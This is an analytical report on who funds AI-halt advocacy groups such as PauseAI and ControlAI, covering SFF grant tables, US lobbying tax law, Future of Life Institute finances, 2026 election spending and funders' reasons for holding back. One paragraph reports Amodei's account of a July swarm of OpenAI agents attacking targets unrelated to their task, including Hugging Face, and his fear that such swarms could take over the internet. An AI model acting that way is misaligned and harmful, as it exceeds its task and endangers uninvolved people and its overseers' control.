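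Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's president and chief executive, were two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025. In 2021, recommenders could not fund an organisation in which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied in 2025, neither could have supported MIRI, and the Main Track's $46,000 reflects only the opinions of the other four.

Nothing of that kind would have stopped the two leading halt advocates on the panel from supporting PauseAI, a protest group, yet it got no grant in 2025. They may have preferred other applicants, or PauseAI may not have been among those they could choose from.

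MIRI took its SFF money as a matching pledge, choosing a one-to-one rate and a deadline of 31 December 2025. SFF announced a pledge of $1,392,000 on top of a speculation grant of $215,000, and its later grants table lists the full $1,607,000 as matching. On those terms, MIRI had to raise an equal amount from other donors to receive it all.

#### How close the others came

After the 2024 and 2025 rounds, SFF worked out what its recommenders would have funded with a bigger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists $10 million in further grants, about half as much again as the round distributed. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI would have received any of it.

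PauseAI and ControlAI are also missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which totals $15 million. It includes $160,000 payable to MIRI, possibly for a project that MIRI hosts. If PauseAI or ControlAI applied in those years, they probably did not narrowly miss out. This is limited evidence, because both lists omit small amounts and often name only the charity that would receive the money, which can be a group's sponsor rather than the group itself.

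### The 2026 round

SFF originally expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million. It now expects $63.64 million, well above the $20 million to $40 million it had planned for all its 2026 rounds together. PauseAI Global is to receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for general support, which it may spend as it thinks best. Neither amount has a matching condition.

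The table lists the halt groups alongside Lightcone and three other well-known recipients. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour, and the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of how AI might develop.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Tallinn, matching | Moskovitz | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | 5.8% |
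| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | – | 3.5% |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | – | $1,360,000 | 2.9% |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | – | $480,000 | 2.4% |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | – | – | 2.1% |
| PauseAI Deutschland | $38,000 | – | – | 0.06% |
| Humans in Control | $23,000 | – | – | 0.04% |

PauseAI Global's total for the round is the tenth largest of 115 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, ahead of the AI Futures Project and most of the research groups. Excluding matching pledges, only three organisations got more from Tallinn.

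The other two grants are small. Humans in Control was a few months old when applications closed in April, and its $23,000 grant would not cover one full-time salary in the United States. A grant of that size may mean a recommender saw some promise in the group but preferred to spend elsewhere, or that the group asked for little.

The 2026 list does not include PauseAI US, ControlAI, Stop AI or general support for MIRI. As with Coefficient, this does not show that the fund refused them, because SFF does not publish the applications it receives. Two research projects that MIRI hosts, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, are to receive a combined $851,000 from SFF.

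The amounts also vary widely from year to year. MIRI's general support went from $54,000 to as much as $1.6 million and then to nothing, while PauseAI Global went from nothing to $1.5 million. The S-Process would produce swings like these even if the groups and their applications stayed the same, because a halt group that depends on one or two enthusiastic recommenders can lose its grant when they leave the panel. SFF warns applicants that past funding is no guarantee and that new recommenders may have different opinions. PauseAI Global would be taking a risk if it hired permanent staff on the assumption that it will get another $1.5 million in 2027.

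### Moskovitz's part

SFF named only Tallinn as a funder when it invited applications for 2026. Moskovitz was first named in the results, which show that he contributed about $29 million to 70 of the 115 listed grants. Tallinn's contribution was about $34 million, including $9 million in matching pledges. That is close to what Tallinn gave in 2025, so nearly all of the round's growth came from Moskovitz.

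How Moskovitz came to join is unclear. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* notes that he stepped down in 2025 as chief executive of Asana, the software company he co-founded. That may have given him more time for philanthropy. SFF's table lists Moskovitz himself as the source of the money and does not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving.

It is also unclear who chose his grants. In an S-Process round with several donors, each donor sets his own curves for deferring to the recommenders, so two donors can use the same panel and end up with very different lists. The 2026 figures look like the product of such a calculation, since a billionaire choosing grants by hand would be unlikely to give as little as $3,000. Moskovitz is listed as giving that amount to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which gets $429,000 and a pledge from Tallinn. Tallinn is listed as giving $1,000 to the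 Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, apart from a matching pledge, and Moskovitz $1,168,000.

If software did produce the list, the $480,000 for PauseAI Global is weak evidence of what Moskovitz thinks about a pause. It would mean that he gave money to a recommender who wanted to fund the group, and that he did not change the result. His decision not to change it is still some evidence, because he could have adjusted the grant and his name now appears publicly beside PauseAI's, the kind of exposure he had complained about in 2024.

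His largest grant in the round, $3 million for Lightcone, is even harder to reconcile with those complaints, because Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone. Another $674,000 of his money is to go to projects hosted by MIRI, which the same withdrawal affected. Either his opinion of these groups has improved, or he is willing to let SFF's recommenders make choices that he would not make through his own foundation. In the second case, SFF's role would resemble that of the independent grantmaker he once proposed.

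The enthusiasm for PauseAI Global seems to have come more from Tallinn's side. Leaving matching pledges aside, Moskovitz paid more than Tallinn in most of the grants they share. PauseAI Global is one of 20 exceptions, with Tallinn paying about two-thirds. Halt groups also received a larger share of Tallinn's money (about 3.2%) than of Moskovitz's (about 1.7%).

### What Tallinn wants to fund

Tallinn has publicly supported a pause since the campaign for one began, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. His philanthropic priorities, published later that year, list six kinds of restriction on AI: data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and global off-switches. Liability and labelling are ordinary regulation. Speed limits and off-switches are much closer to what halt groups want, because a government would need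 some way to limit AI training or shut systems down to enforce a halt.

PauseAI therefore fits Tallinn's stated aims better than many of SFF's other grantees do, yet it received nothing through the fund before 2026. This may be because Tallinn, who has also invested in AI companies, leaves most of the choosing to recommenders. SFF tells them to treat a donor's priorities as guidance, not as binding, so they can support work outside those priorities or pass over work within them.

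His own views probably have the most effect at the start and end of the process. The speculators must consider his priorities when they decide which applicants to let in. At the end, he sets how much money each recommender directs and can change individual grants. In 2026 he could have cut PauseAI Global's $1,017,000 at that last stage, and he did not eliminate it.

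## Who else funds halt groups, and which donors may pay for lobbying?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns in its own name and also makes grants, is probably the biggest spender on halt advocacy apart from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Protest groups otherwise depend on small gifts and a few larger donors, many of whom want to stay anonymous. Lobbying is harder to fund than protest because US tax law sets different rules for foundations, public charities and individuals that pay for it.

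### What US tax law allows

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, taxes these foundations on certain kinds of spending. Its *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists attempts to influence legislation or the outcome of a particular election. So a private foundation owes a tax penalty if it hires lobbyists to press Congress for a halt, or if it gives a charity money on condition that the charity does so.

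A foundation owes tax on a grant earmarked for lobbying. The IRS treats a grant as earmarked if the donor and recipient agree, in writing or in conversation, that the money is for a specific purpose. A general support grant to a public charity comes with no such agreement, so the charity may spend it on lobbying and the foundation owes no tax. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells its funder that it does a small amount of lobbying on mental health law. The grant is not taxable even if the charity spends it on that lobbying. The funder usually owes no tax even if the charity later loses its tax-exempt status for lobbying too much, provided the funder did not know about the loss and does not control the charity.

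Foundations can also support a project that includes some lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants to the project in a given year may not exceed that year's budget for activities other than lobbying. Suppose a halt group plans a $400,000 project on how to verify a treaty, including $100,000 for lobbying Congress. A foundation could give the project up to $300,000, as long as it earmarked none of the money for lobbying.

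The recipient has its own limit on lobbying. A 501(c)(3), the type of nonprofit whose donors get a tax deduction, can make the 501(h) election to have its lobbying measured by how much it spends on it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a sliding scale, which works out as follows for a charity that spends $1.5 million a year, about as much as SFF's 2026 grant to PauseAI Global.

| Part of yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
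|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Whole $1.5 million | 15% | $225,000 |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the charity may spend only a quarter of its $225,000 allowance, or $56,250, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging members of the public to lobby. If it spent $325,000 on lobbying in total, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $100,000. If it lobbied too much over a four-year period, it could lose its tax exemption.

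The quarter limit is awkward for a protest group, whose main strength is supporters who will call their representatives. But the limit applies only to spending, so volunteers' unpaid work uses up very little of it.

Large charities can spend only a small share of their budgets on lobbying. Once a charity's annual spending passes $1.5 million, each extra dollar raises its lobbying limit by five cents, up to a cap of $1 million. A charity reaches the cap when it spends $17 million a year, so one that spends $50 million can use at most 2% of its budget for lobbying. The dollar amounts in the 2001 regulations match those in a guide that MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, had online in August 2026, so inflation has been reducing the limits' real value for at least 25 years.

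A charity that does not make the election faces a vaguer test of whether lobbying is a substantial part of what it does. If it fails the test and loses its exemption, it can owe a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS. Managers who approved the spending knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption can owe another 5%.

The IRS allows a 501(c)(4) to make lobbying its only activity, provided that the legislation is relevant to its purposes. It may also take part in election campaigns as long as that is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A 501(c)(3) charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

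Private foundations can give to a 501(c)(4), but they must supervise how it uses the money. The grant agreement must also expressly forbid lobbying, as the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations* explains. A foundation could pay such a group to make educational videos, for instance, but other donors would have to pay for its lobbying.

Public charities, unlike private foundations, may earmark grants for lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021). Each earmarked grant counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit, and the recipient must also report the money as lobbying when it spends it.

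| Donor | Lobbying by a 501(c)(3) | Lobbying by a 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Only from grants not earmarked for it | No |
| Public charity | Yes, within the donor's own limit | Yes, within the donor's own limit |
| Individual | Yes | Yes, but without a tax deduction |

An individual spending taxed income is the most useful donor for a group that mainly wants to lobby. Very rich donors often hold much of their charitable money in foundations, so someone with billions to give may have much less available for a 501(c)(4).

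These rules let a private foundation fund most of what halt groups do. A march on an AI company's offices is not an attempt to influence legislation, and a book or video that argues for a halt without mentioning a bill usually isn't either. A foundation could also give a protest charity general support without worrying about how much of the money went on lobbying. Lobbying law is therefore a good reason for a foundation not to fund ControlAI's American arm, but it doesn't justify avoiding halt advocacy as a whole.

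Lobbying law matters more as a group gets closer to legislation. In an appeal for funds, Elmore wrote that PauseAI US lobbied for the same reason it protested: to show elected officials that cooperation not to build artificial general intelligence is possible. The group was also helping to develop a California ballot measure on AI companies' liability and looking for people to fund the measure. Asking voters to pass a ballot measure counts as lobbying under US tax law.

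### Halt groups outside the United States

Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, is not bound by the 501(h) limits. It has been an ANBI, the Dutch tax category for charities, since its founding in February 2024. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, an ANBI has to serve the public interest, use its money for its stated goal instead of for profit, and publish certain information. None of these conditions caps lobbying. The foundation's plan for 2026 includes protests and training volunteers as advocates. Its donors can still deduct their gifts from Dutch tax, whereas a 501(c)(3) has to limit its lobbying if it wants to offer donors a deduction.

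This helps less with American money. Most American donors can't use a Dutch tax deduction, and a US private foundation would normally have to supervise a grant to Stichting PauseAI and forbid lobbying with it, as with any recipient that is not an American public charity. The US foundation could instead establish that Stichting PauseAI was equivalent to an American public charity, but it would then have to check that the amount of lobbying was acceptable by American standards. It is simplest for an individual to give the money, as Tallinn and Moskovitz are listed as doing in 2026.

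PauseAI UK says it is not a registered charity because it engages in political activity. Its donors therefore do not get the tax relief available for gifts to British charities.

### The Future of Life Institute and Buterin's gift

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-creator, gave the Future of Life Institute $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Very little of it remains in the institute's own accounts. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* list total assets of $1.8 million at the end of 2023 and $6.3 million at the end of 2024.

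The Future of Life Institute now receives nearly all its money through the Lightcone Foundation, which gave it $45.2 million in 2025. That was more than 99% of its income, according to the institute's *Financial Statements* for that year. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, despite the similar name.

The accounts do not name Buterin, but his gift is the most likely source of the money because no other known donation to the institute is close to it in size. At the 2025 rate of giving, $665 million would last almost 15 years. The institute may have raised much less, though, because selling a large holding of a thinly traded currency pushes down its price.

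The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 and ended the year with enough net assets to cover about five weeks of spending at that rate. It depends on its main donor, the Lightcone Foundation, even more heavily than most safety groups depend on Coefficient. But the institute's director helps run the foundation, so the institute is unlikely to lose its funding for advocating a halt.

Grants to other charities made up $26.7 million of the 2025 spending. The accounts give only the total, so they don't show whether any halt group received part of it. None of the institute's 2023 grants through SFF went to a halt group.

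The institute's other programmes cost $17.6 million, including $5.8 million for marketing and communications. Some of the marketing money presumably promoted the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, but the institute also campaigns on other subjects, and its accounts do not break down the spending by campaign. Even if only a quarter of it supported the call for a ban, that would nearly match what SFF recommended for PauseAI Global in 2026. The institute has given halt groups little traceable money, perhaps partly because it can pay for its own campaign and control the message.

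The institute can also pay for some lobbying. According to its accounts, it is not a private foundation, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) organisations in its tax category count as public charities when foundations give them grants. It could therefore earmark grants for lobbying. With spending above $17 million a year, it would have a lobbying limit of $1 million under the 501(h) election, including at most $250,000 for grassroots lobbying. That limit covers both its own lobbying and any it pays others to do, so the institute could not finance a large lobbying campaign for a halt, however much Buterin's gift was worth.

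The institute also works with organisations that do not ask for a halt. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre helped to start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. The steering committee includes Omidyar, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, and Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt. The coalition's listed plans include coordinating policy, designing alternative AI systems and developing campaign messages, but not seeking a halt. The coalition gives the institute contact with donors from outside AI safety, but these donors have joined a broader cause than PauseAI's.

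### The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly supports individuals, so a grant for halt advocacy could easily appear under a campaigner's name rather than a group's. Typical grants listed by Longterm Wiki, an independent reference site, are $13,000 for translating AI safety writing into Russian and $40,000 for someone moving into the field. It is unclear whether the fund has ever paid for halt advocacy. A grant of its usual size could help a campaigner get started but not pay for a national organisation.

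Halt groups have two possible ways to raise money on Manifund, one of which is to persuade a regrantor. As with SFF's recommenders, one willing regrantor is enough. Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, got $150,000 from a single regrantor, Joel Becker, according to Manifund. The recipients near the top of Manifund's ranking are research and infrastructure groups, which suggests that halt groups have found few willing regrantors.

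The other way is to post a public appeal. PauseAI UK did this when it had about three months of money left at its lowest level of spending. It had raised around £13,000 from individuals in the previous two months, a pace of £78,000 a year, which might cover one or two modest salaries. Donors on Manifund get their money back if a project does not reach its minimum, so a project can receive nothing even if some people donate.

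### Small donors and anonymous donors

Halt groups raise very little from the public by the standards of AI safety funding. In December 2025 PauseAI sought €21,000 for stipends to support at least ten volunteers in 2026, and a few donors promised to match other donations. A few months later, SFF granted PauseAI Global more than 50 times that target.

PauseAI US raised money for software that would let supporters call their representatives through its website and record the calls automatically. It reported that at one point nine supporters had given $6,375 of the $10,000 needed for two years' use. A cautious foundation would not want to earmark money for such a purchase, since the software's main purpose is to help the public lobby.

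PauseAI Global's largest regular support outside SFF may have been a Google Ads grant worth $10,000 a month, which PauseAI lists among its achievements. The grant is advertising credit, so the group cannot use it to pay staff. Google offers such grants to eligible nonprofits in general, and this one is not a sign that the company supports a pause. PauseAI Global is also a minor funder of halt advocacy itself, having given more than €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' projects.

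Donors who give enough to replace a foundation are harder to organise. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, the donor Greg Colbourn proposed that people with at least $100,000 to give pool their money and allocate it using a method adapted from Lightspeed Grants. He said he would consider other arrangements if enough people with less money were interested. A reader later asked how the plan had gone, and it is unclear whether the circle ever made a grant.

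Halt groups may also be able to raise more money from donors who want to stay anonymous. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, wrote that a large fraction of the funding available to the group came on the condition that the donor not be named publicly. He listed several innocent reasons a donor might want this, such as working for an AI company and fearing retaliation, or supporting political candidates whom the industry could target. Some donors also fund think tanks that do not want to be associated with street protest.

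PauseAI UK decided to accept anonymous gifts, but anyone giving more than £1,000 must tell the group who they are. Anyone giving more than £10,000 must also explain where the money comes from and declare major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept. Miller also intends to apply the rules to advisers who steer other people's giving, because he thinks their recommendations matter nearly as much as the donations.

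These checks can reassure the board, but outsiders have to take the board's word. Miller acknowledged that an AI company's rival or an investor betting against AI shares could have reasons to pay for protests. A private review will not persuade critics who already call public distrust of AI manufactured. Miller also found anonymous funding embarrassing for a movement that wants a pause to look like common sense, but he accepted the money because the group urgently needed staff.

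Donor anonymity also makes refusals harder to trace. Miller pointed out that there are so few potential donors that if PauseAI UK confirmed who did not fund it, people could work out who did. It therefore has to keep both private, and any list of known grants will omit some of the money halt groups receive.

### ControlAI's donors

ControlAI's funding sources are unclear, and it has no known grants from SFF or Coefficient. In Britain it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits, and its American arm is a 501(c)(4). Neither form requires it to publish its donors' names.

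ControlAI's legal forms suit its lobbying. In March 2026 British MPs proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes. A US private foundation could not earmark money for such lobbying. Giving the grant to ControlAI's British company would not normally avoid this rule, because that company is not an American public charity either.

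ControlAI wants $50 million a year, far more than any halt group is known to have received. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that this budget would give it "a concrete chance" of winning an international ban on superintelligence in the next few years. Andrea Miotti is ControlAI's founder and chief executive, so the estimate is also a fundraising pitch. The budget would be slightly larger than the Future of Life Institute's total spending in 2025 and almost four-fifths of SFF's 2026 main round.

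A campaign of this size would need a 501(c)(4) or a foreign equivalent if lobbying were a large part of it, because a 501(c)(3) with the same budget could spend only $1 million a year on lobbying. Private foundations could pay for videos and public education, but the lobbying money would have to come mostly from individuals willing to give up a tax deduction.

### Money for elections in 2026

People worried about AI have given much more to American election campaigns than to halt groups. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US races by mid-October 2026. That is about 15 times what SFF has recommended for halt groups since 2023. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research.

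Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, accounts for part of the total. It had raised $11.7 million through a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. That figure is money raised, not spent, so it is not strictly comparable with the total. Both figures date from about three weeks before the vote, and the final totals will be higher.

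This money goes to candidates who favour regulating AI, not to efforts to halt it. Donors told Curi that specific policies were not their main motive, and that they feared industry money would scare politicians into silence. One of them, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI's risks seriously. A candidate who supported safety tests and reporting rules could meet that standard while opposing any limit on how capable AI systems become.

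The industry money came mainly from Leading the Future, a super PAC that began with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the PAC had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. The safety group Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian legislator known for his AI safety bills.

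A candidate's position on AI is hard to infer from who paid for the advertising. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which is close to what halt groups want. It is unclear whether any of the $48 million helped him.

The election spending may still help halt groups indirectly, if it makes politicians less afraid of the industry. But it does not pay their staff, and most of their foundation donors could not have contributed to it. A private foundation faces tax if it tries to influence a particular election, and a 501(c)(3) may not support candidates. The $48 million therefore had to come from individuals, companies and political groups, and a foundation that did not contribute did not necessarily disapprove of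 the spending.

### A call for work on middle powers

In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, two funders of AI safety work, offered about $10 million for projects on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. They expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October, and in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* Astralis promises final decisions within eight weeks, by about mid-December.

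The call is of some use to people who want a halt. It suggests that countries with important positions in chip supply, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could serve as neutral parties in verifying international agreements and help the great powers coordinate. A treaty to stop AI development would need both kinds of help. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter, is one of the six advisers.

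Astralis addressed the call to researchers, writers, builders and conveners. A policy group drafting verification rules would have a reasonable case for a grant, even if it privately hoped governments would use them to enforce a halt. A protest organisation would have to propose something quite different from its usual work.

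## What reasons do funders give for holding back, and do they stand up?

No large funder is known to have published its reasons for not funding groups that advocate halting AI development. Individual staff members have explained some of their thinking, nearly always in a personal capacity, and applicants and observers have guessed at the rest. The fullest account is by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

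Many AI safety donors and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Trevor Levin, who helps allocate Open Philanthropy's AI governance money, admitted in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as tlevin, that the organisation had published less of its thinking on advocacy than would be ideal. He blamed an increasingly adversarial environment, in which openness could undermine its partners' work.

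### A halt is too unlikely

Karnofsky gave this reason in October 2023, although he wanted a halt himself. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if companies built it soon with their approach at the time. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades, on making AI more generally capable and on producing the chips for large training runs.

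He did not expect enough people to agree. Some thought the danger far-fetched. Some expected safety work to keep up, and wanted more advanced systems to do it with. Others accepted the danger but thought it small enough that keeping America ahead of other countries mattered more. So he preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop scaling its models if their capabilities outrun its safeguards. He thought people in all these groups could support a conditional promise, and that governments could later turn it into stricter law.

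The case against funding halt groups is that they use up scarce money and political goodwill on an unattainable goal, while campaigning for conditional commitments might eventually lead to a pause.

But a grant can be worthwhile even if a halt is unlikely. Suppose that a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that a $1.5 million campaign would raise the chance of a halt from 1% to 1.1%. The campaign would then cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and a funder would have to ask whether $1.5 million of research could do better. Nobody knows the real numbers. The important one is how much the money raises the chance of a halt, which can be large or small whatever the starting point.

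The benefit of a halt matters as much as its likelihood. Matthew Barnett, a critic of PauseAI, argued on the forum that delay would do serious harm, because people would wait longer for cures and economic growth. He would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the cut were more like ten points, which he found implausible. Karnofsky could not have held back for Barnett's reason, because he thought the benefits of a full halt would outweigh the harms. He said in a footnote that "at least someone should be trying" to campaign for one, because the attempt would show how far advocates can mobilise the public.

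In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole AI industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

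His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Other industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, said within days that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) adds the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and names Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as the main dissenter.

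Karnofsky's coalition problem looks much smaller after this for a slowdown, but the news is mixed for a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. According to Parekh's summary, he also wants to keep the American lead over China as large as possible and considers a full global pause unlikely any time soon. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected an international slowdown. A treaty depends more on the American government than on Anthropic, so a halt while Trump is in office seems no more likely than before.

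The same administration has shown that it can act fast. Parekh notes that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks. That affected the sale of finished models, and a halt would also have to cover training, but it shows that Washington is sometimes willing to restrain an AI company.

A funder who thinks a halt is improbable has a good reason to keep grants for advocating one small, but Karnofsky's own footnote suggests that this doesn't justify making no grants at all.

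### It is too early, and society may get only one attempt

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, gave the best-known version of this argument when he explained why he had not signed the 2023 pause letter. He thought that any willingness to pause would achieve far more later, when the dangers were closer, and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use it up. He therefore ranked an early pause far down his list of things to ask of policymakers, below alignment research and giving governments the power to supervise the companies. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. Another forum contributor argued that society may get only one chance to pause and should save it for when AI is speeding up its own development tenfold.

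Funders' staff have raised concerns about timing. Karnofsky described how a premature pause could make things worse. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their chips and algorithms, and once it ended they could use all the improvements at once, making progress faster than if nobody had paused. The public might also conclude that the advocates had "cried wolf". Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, thought that public argument could achieve only so much while AI had automated so little of the economy and its failures had killed so few people.

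Holly Elmore of PauseAI US answered that anyone who ever wants a pause has to start asking now. She called the one-shot claim "asinine", arguing that people warm to an idea as they become familiar with it. She also said Shulman had told her he was objecting to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate.

Elmore's point about starting early holds even if Shulman is right about when to pause. The campaign a funder pays for needs years to recruit members and draft laws, and it can ask for a pause that begins only when AI reaches some future capability. The contributor who made the one-shot argument agreed that it could make sense to build the field and prepare legislation in advance, but he still worried that asking for an immediate pause would alienate people who might support a later one.

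Neither side offered much evidence about whether a second attempt to win a pause could succeed. Scientists voluntarily paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, and a moratorium on gain-of-function research (work that can make pathogens more dangerous) followed in 2014. Both ended fairly soon, which shows that people can lift a pause, but they provide little evidence of how voters would respond to a second request to stop a large and profitable industry.

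Amodei's essay weakens this reason more than it weakens any other. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because learning to control dangerous models by studying the weak ones available then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he now calls current models a gold mine for such research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is not a disinterested judge of 2023, since a pause then would have hurt his company, and Karnofsky thought at the time that there was already a huge amount to learn. Both now agree that extra time would be useful, which leaves little support for the claim that it is too early to campaign.

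### Advocacy can backfire, while failed research only wastes effort

Several people inside funding organisations hold some version of this view, and it has also reached applicants secondhand. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, tried to find out why it had failed to raise money by talking to people who knew the funders. These conversations suggested that many funders set a very high bar for advocacy, whereas the former employee had assumed they opposed it in general. They reportedly worried that a weak group might crowd out a better one, or do lasting harm by making AI partisan or entrenching a flawed law. The Center wanted licensing for advanced AI, not a halt, but the same worries apply more strongly to groups that want a halt.

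Karnofsky described one pause he would welcome and one he would not, though he held both opinions with little confidence. He thought it would probably be good if the United States passed a law, with broad public support, against training runs larger than any at the time until there was a scientific way to bound the risks, even if enforcement began weakly and other countries had not yet joined. He thought it would be bad if a president ordered a pause that the next president was likely to cancel, with patchy enforcement and no limits on chips or algorithms. The examples suggest that the danger lies in badly designed pauses, which a funder could make less likely by paying for careful drafting.

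Levin was more concerned about politics. He thought that a radical demand might "poison the well". Policymakers have little time and rely on signals of credibility, so they may dismiss a campaigner's moderate allies along with the campaigner. Campaigners often assume instead that a radical demand will widen the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians take seriously. Levin had noticed that effective groups in Washington tend to pursue small wins that make the next request look smaller. But he knew of little systematic evidence either way and allowed that a mixture of both approaches might be best.

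He also gave a counterexample around the end of 2023, when he praised the Future of Life Institute's work in Europe, including its pause letter. The letter had caused some controversy, he said, but it started a public conversation and gave policymakers context, which made their talks with The Future Society, a quieter policy group, more productive. Campaigners call this the radical flank effect.

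Research can do worse than waste effort, contrary to the other half of the argument, because a successful study of AI capabilities can help companies build more capable systems. Open Philanthropy knew of this risk, and in November 2023 it surveyed people on whether its own new grants for studying language models might accelerate AI. It also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a grant that could have done much more harm than wasting money.

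By 2026 the White House treated AI safety as a partisan subject, but protest groups do not seem to have caused this. Administration officials turned against the safety movement in September, after company leaders called for slower development. Some agreement between the parties remained in Congress. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, notes that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, and that a Republican co-sponsored it. A former insider could fairly reply that this agreement survived because halt groups were small, but that has not been tested with a large group.

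Leicht argues in *the flood* that when large sums enter politics too narrowly and visibly, they rouse opponents and can make candidates avoid a subject altogether. He was writing about AI safety money in general, most of which goes to groups with moderate demands. He recommends spreading the money over a wider range of organisations, which supports giving something to groups seeking a halt as much as it counts against giving any one of them $50 million.

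Of the six reasons, this one should most affect how a funder gives. It supports choosing groups that argue carefully and ask for workable laws. It does not show that halt advocacy does more harm than good on average, and Levin, who took the risk as seriously as anyone, did not claim it does.

### It would cost the donor and its other grantees access and reputation

Dustin Moskovitz complained in 2024 about the reputational cost of grants in general, and Levin's worry about allies is closely related. But nobody at a funder is known to have made Moskovitz's complaint about halt groups in particular, and its application to them is mostly other people's inference. One anonymous forum commenter compared AI policy to a professional football match that a beginner has wandered into, forcing the players to spend their energy guarding against the beginner's mistakes.

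The argument is serious for a donor like Coefficient Giving. Many of its grantees need access to officials, and the Horizon fellows it supports work inside government. If a protest offends a senator's staff, all of these people may lose access, and the protest group will not bear that loss. A donor with hundreds of grantees has to consider such effects, even though a donor with only one can ignore them.

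Open Philanthropy was willing to accept some controversy. According to Levin, its staff spent time in 2023 finding signatories for the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement was alarming, but it proposed no particular policy and famous scientists signed it.

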